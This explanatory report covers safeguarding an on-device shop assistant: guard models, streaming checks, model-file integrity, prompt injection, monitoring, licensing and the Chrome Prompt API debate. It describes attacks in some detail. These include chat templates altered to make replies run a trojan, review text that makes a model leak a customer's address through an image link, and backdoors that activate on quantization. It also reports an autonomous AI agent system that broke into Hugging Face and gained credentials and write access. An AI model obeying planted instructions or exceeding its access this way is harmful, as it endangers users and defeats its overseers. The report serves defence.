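Some guards write out their reasoning before they decide, which would be slow in a browser. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained a reasoning guard and a 395-million-weight guard without reasoning on the same data. Reasoning didn't improve accuracy, and leaving it out cut computation by a factor of about 100. Na adds that current tests may be too easy to show a benefit from reasoning. Published delays may also not apply to users' devices. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports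 7.8 milliseconds for its smallest guard, but measured this on an H100, a data-centre chip.

A general guard is likely to be weakest on the mistake the retailer fears. In tests by Cruz Filho and colleagues, the guards recognised only about 14% of the harmful-advice prompts, and the 8B original did no better. They passed many of the others as safe, because bad advice often looks harmless on its own. For example, "Yes, you can use the descaler after the spray" contains nothing offensive or violent. This evidence is indirect because the team tested prompts rather than replies, but it suggests that the retailer shouldn't expect a ready-made guard to catch that sentence.

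The retailer could train a small guard on right and wrong answers about its own products. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) also found ready-made guards unreliable from one task to another, and trained small classifiers for each task instead. Harmful examples will be rare in the shop's data, so they need extra weight in training. Cruz Filho and colleagues multiply the weight of each harmful example by the square root of the ratio of harmless to harmful examples, up to a limit of 12. With 9,900 harmless and 100 harmful examples, each harmful one counts about ten times as much as a harmless one. Without this weighting, recall for one of their smallest guards fell from 48.7% to 26.0%.

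### Why most blocked replies may be harmless

Suppose the assistant writes 10,000 replies, 100 of them harmful, and a guard has 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate. The guard catches 90 harmful replies and misses 10. It also blocks 198 of the 9,900 harmless replies, so only 31% of the 288 replies it blocks are harmful.

The table repeats the calculation with the rates that Cruz Filho and colleagues measured.

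| Guard | Harmful replies caught | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies blocked | Harmful share of blocked replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90 | 10 | 198 | 31% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | 77 | 23 | 1,023 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 71 | 29 | 380 | 16% |

The same team reports a precision of more than 98% for both guards, but its test set contained almost ten harmful prompts for every harmless one, so the figure does not apply to a cleaning shop, where nearly all questions are harmless. The shop's false-alarm rate may be lower than the test's, because the team deliberately chose many harmless prompts that look dangerous. However, a cleaning shop also gets plenty of those, such as "What kills mould?"

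F1 scores depend on the mix in the same way. The guard in the first row would have an F1 of 94 on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, but 46 on the shop's traffic.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the page does next. If the page hides the reply, 198 customers lose a good answer. If it adds a line telling the customer not to mix products, a false alarm does very little harm, so the retailer can use a more sensitive guard.

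A second guard can also recheck whatever the first one flags. *PGuard* (2026) describes this arrangement, in which a method that takes little compute scores all text and a stronger guard checks flagged content. If the second guard had the same rates as the first and made independent mistakes, it would confirm 81 of the 90 harmful replies and wrongly block only 4 of the 198 harmless ones, but 19 harmful replies would get through instead of 10. In practice, two guards often make the same mistakes, so the second would probably correct fewer false alarms.

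A separate guard isn't the only option, since the side network that Aliev and colleagues built can also screen prompts.

A guard in the page could catch bad advice from a replaced build, provided the attacker hasn't replaced the guard as well.

### Checking a reply while it streams

Assistants usually display each word as the model produces it. If the guard checks only the complete reply, the customer may have read the dangerous part before the check begins. The page can hide the reply until the check finishes, but with a 300-token reply on an integrated graphics chip, the customer would see nothing for about 12 seconds.

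Checking partial text is faster but gives the guard less context. For example, a reply might begin "You can use both products" and continue "but never on the same day." *SentGuard* (2026) reports that checking every token leads to unstable decisions and frequent false alarms. Its own guard checks whole sentences and displays each one only after it passes. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) also checks at the end of each sentence, but gives the guard the whole answer so far.

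More checks also make a false alarm more likely, because one alarm is enough to stop the reply. If a guard had a 2% chance of a false alarm at each of ten sentences, and the checks were independent, it would wrongly stop 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18% of harmless replies. Real checks on the same reply are closely related, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 2%. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard checks every token and raises an alarm only after two suspicious tokens in a row. Its smallest model scores 79.2 on English replies, against 82.0 for the version that reads the whole reply. In about 86% of 813 test replies, the first alarm fell in the sentence that people had marked as the start of the problem.

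Repeated checks take computing power too. A guard that rereads the reply from the start after every 32 tokens processes 1,760 tokens in total to check a 320-token reply. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard avoids this by processing each token once.

Simple rules can also run on a stream. For example, the shop's page could stop any reply that mentions both a bleach and an acid. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) studies rules like this one, which need two conditions to be true. The program records that the first condition has occurred, so it doesn't have to search the whole reply again, and it must hold back the piece of text that completes the pair. Its decision must also be the same however the software divides the text.

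The shop can avoid most of this trouble by keeping replies short. A sixty-token reply takes about 2.5 seconds to generate on the same chip, a tolerable wait, so the page can check the whole reply before showing any of it.

### What Apple and Google build in

Apple's Foundation Models framework, which lets apps use the language model in its operating systems, includes guardrails. According to Apple's talk, these check both the model's input and its output. The input includes the developer's instructions, the user's prompts and any calls to other tools. The output check is meant to block harmful replies even when a prompt is written to get past the input check. When a guardrail blocks something, the app receives an error and has to tell the user. Apple says developers remain responsible for their own apps, and it recommends further layers of protection for each use.

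These checks are harder for a user to alter than code in a web page because they are part of the operating system. But they protect Apple's model, so a retailer that ships its own model doesn't get them.

Guardrails can also block harmless requests. In Apple's forum thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a developer working on camping features reported that more than half of the prompts failed, including questions about purifying water. In one test version, the guardrails blocked another developer's question about the capital of France but allowed one about the capital of Gondor. Apple fixed that problem in the next version, and an Apple employee replied that the company was working to reduce false alarms. The employee also said that the user's language and region settings affect the guardrails, so developers need to test in each market.

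An operating system update can change the checks after an app is on sale. In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, a developer reports that requests that used to work began to fail around the release of iOS 26.5. Another developer, in *Foundation Models*, found that the model in a test version of iOS 27 refused every prompt from a health app, even though the guardrail had passed them. These individual complaints don't show how common the problem is.

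A blocked reply can be dangerous. In *Improved Guardrails Error Handling*, the developer of an app for reducing social media use explains that the app asks the model whether a user seems to be in deep distress, so that it can display crisis support. The guardrails often block the answer, so the app doesn't know to offer help. A cleaning shop could have the same problem when a customer writes that she has breathed in fumes, so the emergency message must not depend on the model.

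Google's documentation for Gemini Nano in Chrome gives web developers less information to plan with. MDN's guide to the Prompt API doesn't describe a safety filter or an error for a blocked reply. A shop that uses Gemini Nano should test how the model handles dangerous questions and add its own checks, as it would with its own model.

### Sending replies to a server

The page could send each question and reply to the retailer's server, where a larger guard would check them. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports a median delay of only 19 to 25 milliseconds for a server-side guard, and no more than about 61 milliseconds for nine requests in ten, excluding network time. The retailer can also update a server guard immediately and keep a record of what it blocks.

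If a server checks the model's replies, customers lose the privacy of a local model, and the check doesn't work offline. A user who controls the device can also change the page to ignore the server's result, because the reply is already in the computer's memory when the result arrives.

For the ordinary customer, the page can reduce the loss of privacy by sending only the replies that the local guard flags. With the first guard in the table above, 288 of the 10,000 replies would go to the server and the other 97% would stay on the device. The flagged replies may be the most personal, so the page should ask the customer before sending them. The server would never receive the 10 harmful replies that the local guard missed.

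The retailer could instead let a server model answer the difficult questions. Google's Firebase supports combining on-device and cloud-hosted models, as described in *Build hybrid experiences in Web apps with on-device and cloud-hosted models*. The server then controls those answers completely, but it also has to receive the questions.

### A layered design for the shop's assistant

The retailer mainly wants to ensure that no customer follows advice to combine dangerous products. The page should therefore check each message with ordinary code before running the model. If a message suggests that someone has already mixed products or feels ill, the page immediately shows fixed text telling them to get into fresh air and call the emergency services or a poison centre. If the message names two products, the page shows the chemist's answer for that pair, so the customer who asks about the acidic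 descaler and the bleach spray gets her warning at this step.

Another customer asks whether the kettle stuff is all right after the mould spray. The page finds no product names, so it passes the question to the model, which can return only a question type and catalogue numbers. If the model identifies both products, the page looks them up in the table. If it returns "unknown" for either one, the page shows a message telling the customer not to combine them and to read the names off the labels. The model may still misclassify the question, for example by labelling a question about mixing as one about stains.

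For questions about a single product, the model writes a short reply based on the product sheet, with no reviews in the prompt. Before showing the reply, the page waits until it is complete and checks it for a second product or ingredient. If it finds one, it shows the table's answer instead. A small guard model trained on the shop's own examples then checks the remaining replies, and if it flags one, the page adds a warning and a link to the product sheet. All of this works offline. When there is a connection, the page can offer to send a doubtful question to the server.

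Suppose 100 customers ask about dangerous combinations. If the name search catches 80, the model's classification catches 15 of the other 20, and the checks on the reply catch 3 of the last 5, two customers get an uncorrected answer. The real numbers could be worse, because an unusual product name may get past every layer. The retailer should test the layers together, using wording from customers' letters. A permanent warning beside the chat box never to mix cleaning products would also reach the customers whom every layer misses.

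## Tampering, updates and monitoring after release

A visitor's browser runs whatever files it receives, even if they differ from those the retailer tested and released. These files include the weights, the page and its scripts, the runtime, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the chat template (a short script that arranges the instructions and the customer's message into a prompt). *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a malicious adapter can change a model's behaviour without changing the base weights, and that an altered tokenizer can split dangerous words differently.

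### Where an attacker can replace a file

Many pages fetch these files from other companies' servers. According to Steiner (2026), in *Experimenting with the proposed Cross-Origin Storage API in Transformers.js*, the library downloads its models from Hugging Face by default, and its WebAssembly runtime from jsDelivr, a content delivery network that hosts files for other sites. Steiner's sample code fixes the library at version 4.2.0 but specifies the model only by name, so the browser downloads "main", the current version. Anyone who takes over the model owner's account can change the model for every site that loads it this way.

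Attackers already use Hugging Face to spread malicious models. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories and found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads. Two came from an account called Mir2k and hid a Windows trojan after the last of the weights, where runtimes don't read. The trojan gives an attacker remote control of a computer. On 26 November the account changed the chat template so that every reply began with a command to unpack and run the trojan (ThreatRoundup, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT*, 2026). A web page can't run that command, so a shopper would have to copy it into Windows by hand. But a similar change to the shop's template could make the assistant begin every reply with dangerous advice.

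Attackers can also break into the repository itself. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system got into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and gained access to several credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds that the agents had obtained write permissions, so they may have been able to tamper with some files.

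An encrypted connection confirms which server the browser has reached, but someone who controls that server can still send a different file, as W3C's draft web standard *Subresource Integrity* (2026) points out.

Scripts from other companies are a further risk. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a retail website that loads a chatbot through an external script. If an attacker alters that script, it runs with the same powers as the site's own code, so it can read what customers type and switch off the guard model.

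An attacker can edit a model stored on a device. Huang and colleagues describe TYPHON, which rewrites selected weights in a phone app's model while keeping its ordinary answers accurate. To harm someone else, though, the attacker has to get the altered model onto that person's phone. Huang and colleagues consider it impractical to insert malicious code by repackaging an app already on users' devices. Malware that already controls a customer's computer could alter the shop's model, but it could also do much worse things.

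### Pins, signatures and origins

A page can pin a version by requesting a specific revision of a file instead of the latest. This protects the shop if someone takes over the model owner's account and uploads a new version. It doesn't protect against a compromised host, which can return any file. A pin can also keep a bad file in use. A developer who had pinned a Mir2k model before 26 November would have avoided the altered template but still had the trojan.

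A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and it reveals any change to them. The developer can sign the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The page can then accept each new release signed with the same key, without a new hash in its code. Google (2025) offers a package for signing models and plans to build it into the upload process of model repositories.

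The signature has to cover every file. *ShadowLogic* (2025) describes backdoors in a model's computational graph, the list of operations in an ONNX file. Checking only the weights would miss these backdoors. *BadEngram* (2026) uses a signed manifest that lists the hash of every file in an approved release, and its checker rejects missing, extra or altered files. In a test on a full model, the checker flagged exactly the six blocks of weights that the attack had changed.

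The same check would pass a model that was malicious when the developer signed it. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier attack in which a model behaves normally at full precision, but rounding to 8 bits activates a hidden backdoor. A retailer that started from such a model could sign the compressed build in good faith. Signatures also fail if an attacker steals the private key, and they don't detect changes made after the check. An old build's signature stays valid, so an attacker could send customers last year's version, with its known faults, unless the page also requires a minimum version number.

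Browsers also isolate each origin, which is roughly each website, so other sites can't access the shop's stored model. Song and colleagues rely on this isolation to protect their runtime's memory of earlier replies, which may contain personal details. But a script loaded by the shop's own page runs inside the shop's origin, so isolation doesn't stop the compromised chatbot script.

### Checking a model file

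SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. A tiny change in the input gives a completely different hash. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as a given file.

Steiner gives the hash of one file from a small speech-recognition model, which begins 950978b1. A page would check that file like this:

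1. Before release, the developer calculates the hash of the tested file and gets 950978b1 and the other 56 digits.
2. The developer writes all 64 digits into the page's script as the expected value.
3. The visitor's browser downloads the file from the host.
4. The browser calculates the hash of the bytes that arrived.
5. If all 64 digits match, the page passes the file to the runtime. If even one differs, the page discards the file.

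The browser can do the last two steps itself if the page supplies the expected hash with its download request, as a SitePoint tutorial shows. Under W3C's rules, however, a browser ignores a hash if it doesn't recognise the name of the hash function, and it accepts the file if no other hash is left. A developer who typed "sha265" instead of "sha256" would have no check, so the retailer should test the page with a deliberately altered file.

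Steiner's claim that most apps have no practical way to verify the weights they download seems too pessimistic for a shop that ships one known file. The check is also fast enough. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that checking a 100 GB model takes several minutes on an ordinary processor. At five minutes per 100 GB, checking the retailer's 1.1 GB build would take a little over three seconds.

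The check fails if the attacker also controls the page. Someone who has broken into the shop's web server can delete the check, or replace the expected hash in the script with the malicious file's hash so that the page accepts the malicious file and rejects the real one. *Trust on Reload* (2026) warns that a compromised server can send altered code at any time without leaving traces. Mozilla's *Trustworthy JavaScript for the Open Web* (2026) adds that the server can send it only to selected users, so the retailer could open its own page every day and see nothing wrong.

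A partial remedy is to keep the page and the model file with different hosts, under different logins, so that breaking into the file host isn't enough. A stronger one is Web Application Integrity, Consistency and Transparency (WAICT), a proposed web standard that Rosenberg explains in *Improving the trustworthiness of Javascript on the Web*. The site lists the hashes of its files in a manifest and enters the manifest's hash in a public log that nobody can alter undetected. The browser checks that the manifest is in the log and that the page's code matches it. If that code contains the expected hash of the weights, the log covers the model too. An attacker could still log a malicious version, but researchers could find it later. In May 2026 Mozilla had an early prototype in a test version of Firefox and described it as unfinished.

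### Instructions hidden in text

An attacker may not need to change any file. In prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in text that the model is supposed to treat as information, and the model follows them. The model receives the developer's instructions, the customer's question and any text from the page as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in its design forces it to follow only the developer's instructions.

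Browser assistants are exposed to prompt injection because they often process the page the user is viewing. In 7 of Song and colleagues' 11 test tasks, the prompt included up to 1,536 tokens of web content. If the page lets strangers write product reviews, one of them can put instructions to the model in a sentence or two of that content. Running the model locally doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need access to the user's computer.

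The harm depends on what the page lets the model see and do. If the model can only display text, the worst result is bad advice or a link to a fraudulent site. If the page also gives it the customer's order history, instructions in a product review could make the model end its reply with an image whose web address contains the customer's home address. When the page displays the reply as formatted text, the browser requests the image and sends the home address to the attacker's server, even though the model runs entirely on the customer's computer. The page can prevent this by displaying replies as plain text. It can also set a content security policy, which limits the servers the page may contact.

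Giving the assistant tools increases the possible harm. If it can cancel orders or change delivery addresses, an injected instruction might make it do so. The other three models Düzgün found targeted coding agents that can run commands on the user's computer. Their chat templates contained instructions for the agent to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is".

*The Web-CLI* suggests using ordinary software to control commands written by a small local model. The software compares each command with a list of real ones, runs it so that the user can undo it, and returns the result to the model for correction. This is designed to catch the model's mistakes, such as invented commands, but "Cancel order 4417" is a real command and would pass even if a review had prompted it. The shop would also need to ask the customer before acting and check her permissions on the server. An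 assistant that only answers questions about cleaning products is safer with no tools and no access to orders.

### Updates and old copies

The page can fetch a corrected build at the customer's next visit, unless the device is still using saved files. Chrome for Developers recommends that apps store their models on the device, and the Web-CLI's video editor also stores the page. A service worker, a script that sits between the page and the network, answers requests from saved copies so the app opens offline.

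If the shop copied that design exactly, even a customer who is online might get the old page along with the old model. The service worker should therefore request the current version from the server first and use the saved copy only when there is no connection. Devices sometimes update by accident. For example, iOS may delete a web app's stored files when space runs short, and the customer then downloads the current build next time.

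According to Rosenberg, app stores ensure that nobody has altered a native app on its way to the user, that all users get the same app, and that there is a public record of its versions. Security researchers can also examine the app before people install it. If the app downloads its model separately, its package can include the model's expected hash, which an intruder on the file host can't change. Corrections take longer, however, because a new version has to go through the store and each user's device has to install it. A developer can correct a web page within minutes, but an attacker who controls the server can spread a malicious version just as fast.

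Neither route can recall a file that someone has copied. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five malicious repositories, but on the same day KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the files still available from Ollama, another distributor of local models, where the page showed 173 downloads. The file's SHA-256 hash matched that of the file Düzgün had analysed.

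The retailer can build a switch that withdraws old builds from devices that still run its page. Before starting the model, the page fetches a small signed file that might read "minimum build 7, valid for seven days". If the device holds build 6, the page shows only fixed answers until build 7 has downloaded. The switch doesn't work on a device that is offline, a copy in someone else's software, or a page whose user has deleted the check.

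The expiry date limits the first of these gaps, because the page stops using the model if it can't renew the file within seven days. A shorter period would withdraw bad builds sooner, but it would also disable the assistant sooner for customers who are offline. A server failure that outlasts the period would disable it for everyone. The fixed warnings about mixing products should keep working even when the assistant is disabled.

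### What "zero egress" means

The retailer can't fix a fault it doesn't know about, but to learn of one it may have to collect what customers write. The Web-CLI, published in August 2026, rules out such collection under a principle it calls zero egress, which means the user's files, prompts and results never leave the device. The app may still download its own code and model.

Users can check this themselves by opening the Network tab in the browser's developer tools and looking for outgoing requests while they use the app. The paper reports that this check, run on every operation in its video editor, showed no requests during processing.

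The paper describes zero egress as a guarantee that the architecture enforces, but its discussion describes two ways data could still leave. The page around the model could open a connection and send data, so privacy depends on the application not doing so. A compromised WebAssembly file could also leak data through the browser's own functions.

The Network tab shows only what the page did during one session. A dishonest page could save the conversation and send it a week later, so disconnecting from the internet while chatting doesn't guarantee privacy either. The server could also send different code on a later visit. The Web-CLI argues that users could see such a change by checking again, whereas *Trust on Reload* describes it as leaving no traces. For a shop, the view in *Trust on Reload* is more realistic, because hardly any customer will inspect the code at each visit.

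### Learning of failures

The Web-CLI's own tools contain no analytics. A retailer that also leaves out analytics will learn of a bad answer only if a customer reports it. The retailer can learn more in several ways, but each reduces customers' privacy somewhat.

| Method | What leaves the device | What the retailer can learn | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| User reports | One conversation that the customer chooses to send | The exact question and answer | Mistakes that customers don't notice |
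| Opt-in samples | Conversations from volunteers | Failures nobody expected | Rare failures, and people who decline |
| Local counters | Nothing, unless the customer shares the totals | How often the guard or a fixed rule acted | Failures that no check detected |
| Aggregated statistics | Totals with random noise added | Differences between builds | The wording of any answer |

Customer reports intrude least on privacy, but a customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain. If ten customers get the same dangerous advice and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that the retailer hears from at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

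Opt-in samples can reveal mistakes that customers don't notice, but finding rare faults takes large samples. Suppose a retailer has 10,000 conversations a month and customers agree to share 2% of them, or 200. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations has an 18% chance of appearing in that sample. For a 95% chance, the retailer would need about 3,000 conversations, which would take 15 months to collect. Volunteers may also ask different questions from other customers, and someone who has just breathed in fumes is unlikely to stop to share data.

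Counters can record how often the guard flagged a reply, without storing the reply. To combine them more privately, each device can add noise before it answers. Once a month, the retailer asks whether the guard has flagged anything. The page tosses a virtual coin. On heads it tells the truth, and on tails it tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. If the true share of devices with a flagged reply is p, the expected share of "yes" answers is

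y = p/2 + 1/4

If 27% of 10,000 devices answer "yes", the retailer can estimate that p is 4%, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. Without the noise, the margin would be about 0.4 points. A single "yes" reveals little about a customer, because a quarter of the devices with nothing to report also give that answer. But repeated answers from the same device reveal more, and the server still receives each device's network address.

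The page should send any such message as readable text, so that a customer can read all of it in the browser's Network tab. W3C's draft offers a good pattern for reporting technical faults. When a page tries to load a script without the required hash, the browser can report the addresses of the page and the blocked file, without including any text from the user.

### A dangerous answer from build 6

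On a Monday, a customer presses the shop's report button. The assistant has told her she can use the descaler straight after "the loo tablets", which contain bleach. The page didn't recognise that name, the model answered as if she had asked only about the descaler, and the guard didn't block the reply. The page shows her the conversation and the build number before she sends them, and the retailer reproduces the answer the same afternoon.

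The retailer's quickest fix is to add "loo tablets" to the page's list of product names, so that the page shows the chemist's warning before the model runs. The list is only a few kilobytes, and customers get the new version as soon as they open the page with a connection, even if build 6 is still on their device. The retailer also uses the withdrawal switch to limit build 6 to fixed answers, because customers may have other names for the tablets. It then retrains the model, repeats its tests on the compressed file, and releases build 7 on Friday.

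Suppose 10,000 devices held build 6 on Monday. During the week, 6,000 of them load the page online and get the new list. Another 3,000 don't load the page and will get the list the next time they load it online. The remaining 1,000 run the assistant offline, for an average of two conversations each. If one conversation in 1,000 raises this question and build 6 always gets it wrong, the retailer should expect two more dangerous answers that week. By the following Monday, the seven-day limit has stopped the model on any device that is still offline.

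The retailer can't count those 1,000 devices, because they send it nothing. If devices include their build number in update requests, the retailer can count only those that connect. Harm to a customer before the update arrives may raise a question of liability. But the shop's order records show who bought both the tablets and the descaler, so the retailer can e-mail those customers a warning on the first day, while build 7 is still in training.

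## Rules set by model makers, browsers and app stores

Build 7 is still mostly someone else's model, and the base-model maker's licence sets conditions for distributing it. A shop that also publishes an app or a browser extension must accept the store's rules. A shop that uses the browser's built-in model instead must accept the browser maker's terms, which are part of a long dispute over Chrome's Prompt API.

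### What the base model's licence requires

Companies publish their weights under quite different licences. Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive software licence, and Google chose the same licence for Gemma 4 in 2026. Gemma 3 and earlier versions come with Google's own Gemma Terms of Use. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama and kept the same basic terms for Llama 4, released in April 2025. The smallest Llama 4 model has 109 billion weights, about 61 GB at 4.5 bits each, so a web shop that wanted Llama would have to use a small Llama 3.2 model.

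| | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 | Apache 2.0 (Gemma 4, Qwen3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping a fine-tuned build | Allowed, but companies that had over 700 million monthly users at the model's release need Meta's permission | Allowed | Allowed |
| What must go with the file | Licence and a notice file | Terms, a notice file and a note of changes | Licence, existing notices and a note of changes |
| Branding | "Built with Llama", and a model name that begins with "Llama" | None | None |
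| Forbidden uses | Meta's acceptable use policy | Google's prohibited use policy for Gemma | None |
| Terms for users | A copy of the licence | The use restrictions, in an enforceable agreement | A copy of the licence |

With Llama 3.2, the retailer would have to put the licence and notice beside the model file, show "Built with Llama" on the page, and call the model something like Llama-Shop-Helper. Meta's policy also forbids hiding known dangers of an AI system from its users. A retailer that knew about build 6's advice on loo tablets and did not tell users might therefore breach its licence.

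Gemma 3 takes more legal work because the retailer has to include Google's restrictions in its own terms with customers. Terms that customers accept at checkout may not be enough, since anyone can chat with the assistant without buying anything. Gemma 4 and Qwen3 are simpler choices because their license, Apache 2.0, has no such requirement.

The retailer has to check the licence for the exact model as well as the family. Qwen2.5-3B, which Kaya tested, has a research licence that excludes commercial use, although the 0.5B and 1.5B versions are under Apache 2.0. Meta doesn't license Llama 4 or the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 to companies based in the European Union, though people there may use products that companies based elsewhere build with them. The retailer should keep a copy of the licence that came with the revision it downloaded.

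### What a licence can enforce offline

A base-model maker can't see what an offline model writes, so it usually learns of a breach of its terms only when someone complains or posts the output. The Gemma terms reserve Google's right to restrict use remotely, but Google has no way to do so when the model runs from a GGUF file in llama.cpp.

The maker can most easily enforce its terms against the retailer, which has a public website and a business to protect. Meta, for example, can end the licence of a company that breaks its terms, and the company must then delete the model and stop using it. The maker can also ask a host to take the file down, but neither step removes the copies that visitors have already saved.

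A licence is much harder to enforce against the visitor who saves the weights and trains the refusals out of them. The maker would have to find him first. He may never have opened the licence file, so he could argue that he agreed to nothing. How far copyright protects weights is also unsettled. The retailer would face the same difficulties in enforcing a ban on copying its fine-tuned version, although a watermark might help it prove where a rival's model came from.

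The licences also shift risk towards the retailer. All of them disclaim warranties, and Meta's requires the licensee to cover Meta's losses if a third party sues over the licensee's use or distribution of Llama.

### App and extension stores

An app store can refuse to publish an app or remove it from sale, which a model's licence can't do. The retailer's assistant faces this check in a phone app but not on a web page.

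Apple's acceptable use requirements for the Foundation Models framework forbid developers from using the system's model for illegal purposes or getting around its guardrails. While Apple still supported adapters, developers could train one freely but needed a permission called an entitlement to put it in a published app. These terms don't cover a model that the retailer ships itself, but Apple's general App Review Guidelines do. An app that needs to download extra files when it first opens must state their size and ask the user before downloading them, so the retailer's app would need to ask before fetching its 1.1 GB build. It would also need the customer's explicit permission to send personal data to another company's AI, for example to check a reply that the local guard had flagged.

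Google Play's policy on AI-generated content makes developers responsible for preventing their apps from generating offensive material. Users must be able to report such material without leaving the app, and developers should use the reports to improve their filters. The policy covers apps in which a chatbot is a central feature, wherever the model runs. An offline assistant could save a report and send it once the phone reconnects. A shopping app with a small help box might fall outside the policy, but a report button is still worth including.

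The rules of browser extension stores focus more on where code comes from. The Chrome Web Store requires an extension's package to contain all the code it runs, including WebAssembly, but lets the extension download data. Mozilla also bans remote code in Firefox extensions. An extension could therefore fetch GGUF weights from a server as long as its runtime was in the package. With WebLLM, the developer would also have to package the compiled library for each model, and adding a library would require a new version of the extension. Reviewers can inspect the packaged code, but they can't tell from the weights what advice the model will give.

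### The withdrawn review of the Prompt API

The web has no store to approve new features. Browser makers discuss them in public, often through the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), and each decides what to ship. In May 2025 Google asked W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews the design of web features, to look at the Prompt API.

W3C TAG's *Prompt API* (2025), its public review record, shows that members disagreed from the start. One thought the API would spread each browser maker's model through that browser's market share. Another called the API "good and needed" and preferred to trust a model on the device.

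In a review published on 26 August 2025, the TAG objected that the API guaranteed no common standard of quality or behaviour, so developers couldn't write portable, testable code. The TAG also warned that sites could secretly use visitors' computers to answer other people's prompts, as some had used them to mine cryptocurrency.

Domenic Denicola, a Chrome engineer, replied the same day that the review was inaccurate. The TAG had quoted a passage about structured output that he said was not in Google's document, and had wrongly complained that the API did not support schemas. He suspected that the TAG had used a language model. In the e-mailed version of his reply, he added that the TAG, or its language model, had not read the specification very carefully. The TAG's notes from earlier that month include a remark that a draft looked as if ChatGPT had written it.

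The TAG withdrew the review the next morning. Lola (2025) apologised on its behalf for a review that had not been thorough or accurate and promised a new one, but didn't mention how the TAG had written the original.

The main objection still applied after the withdrawal, because Denicola hadn't denied that outputs would vary between models. He complained that the review kept repeating the point. He also went too far in one of his own corrections, arguing that prompt injection wasn't a concern because the developer supplies the prompts. A shop that includes product reviews in a prompt is supplying text written by strangers. On domenic.me he does treat injection as a problem for Chrome's summarising and translation tools.

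The TAG's members failed to agree on a resolution, so in their second review, which Cáceres (2025) posted on 10 November, they encouraged further experiments and listed their concerns. One was that developers might write prompts that worked well with only one model. Another was that if open-weight models proved too weak, the cost of licensing a commercial one could shut out small browsers, though the members disagreed about whether that would be reasonable. They also suggested that the browser should ask before downloading a model of several gigabytes and tell the user how much disk space would be left.

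Google followed some of the TAG's advice, renaming parts of the API and leaving sampling settings such as temperature out of the version for websites. In April 2026 it posted its proposal to ship on blink-dev and described the TAG's issues as addressed. Rick Byers of Google, one of the launch's three approvers, noticed that all 14 issues filed after the review were still open and had few comments. The team replied that it had dealt first with anything it couldn't fix after launch. Byers accepted this and approved the launch.

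### The launch and the 4 GB download

Chrome 148 brought the Prompt API to websites on 5 May 2026. Shopifreaks' *Google ships Chrome Prompt API embedding Gemini Nano despite formal opposition* (2026) reports that Chrome had already downloaded the 4.27 GB model to eligible computers without asking. It also lists the TAG as a formal opponent of the API, which overstates the TAG's position, since its members couldn't agree. In *Lazy and Prompt*, Ott also complained that the download was silent and that Chrome downloads the model again if the user removes it.

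According to Google's guide, however, the download begins the first time a site uses the API. The page must check that the visitor has recently clicked or typed something before starting the download. Both accounts could be true, because other Chrome features also use an on-device model and may trigger the download before any site uses the API.

A click that starts a model download isn't informed consent if the user doesn't know how large the file is. A customer who clicks "Help me choose a descaler" has no reason to expect a download that takes over 11 minutes at 50 megabits per second. A responsible site would state the size first and offer customers who decline another kind of help.

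Google later expanded its documentation to explain how to disable the model. Employers have two controls, which Google described in its proposal. One stops Chrome from downloading the model, and the other blocks websites from using it but leaves Chrome's other on-device AI features working. A shop that relies on the Prompt API therefore needs an alternative for customers at work and for those whose computers are too weak to run the model.

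### Would websites come to depend on one model?

Mozilla opposed the API in issue 1213 of its public list of standards positions. CyberInsider describes a detailed rebuttal there by Mozilla's Jake Archibald, who argued that developers naturally adjust their instructions to the quirks of the model they test with. His example, quoted on Hacker News, involved announcements for a home automation system. Gemini sounded too American for his British-voiced speaker. When he told it that the voice was British, it produced a bad imitation, which he had to tone down with further instructions.

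Those extra instructions might make a different model worse. Suppose the retailer adds "Answer in one short sentence" because Gemini Nano rambles. A model that is already brief might then leave out a safety warning. Archibald expected developers to detect the model and write separate code for each, as they did for different browsers in the early 2000s. A browser with a better model could look worse because sites had tuned their prompts to a rival's model.

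Maciej Stachowiak, who leads WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari, called this risk "calcification". He asked what Google would do if sites came to depend on Gemini Nano's quirks, since any remedy, such as switching models, could break those sites. Google's April proposal had recorded no position from WebKit. MDN's *Prompt API* page now warns that two browser vendors oppose the feature.

Byers acknowledged the risk but thought waiting was risky too, because people might leave the web for closed chatbot apps if websites couldn't offer similar features. He said Chrome could deliberately break sites' dependence on one model if necessary. As a precedent, he noted on blink-dev that Chrome had once broken mobile Gmail to match the web standard and Firefox.

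Denicola sympathised with Mozilla but supported the launch. He expected developers to use the model for optional features, and thought that having different models in different browsers would push them to write portable prompts.

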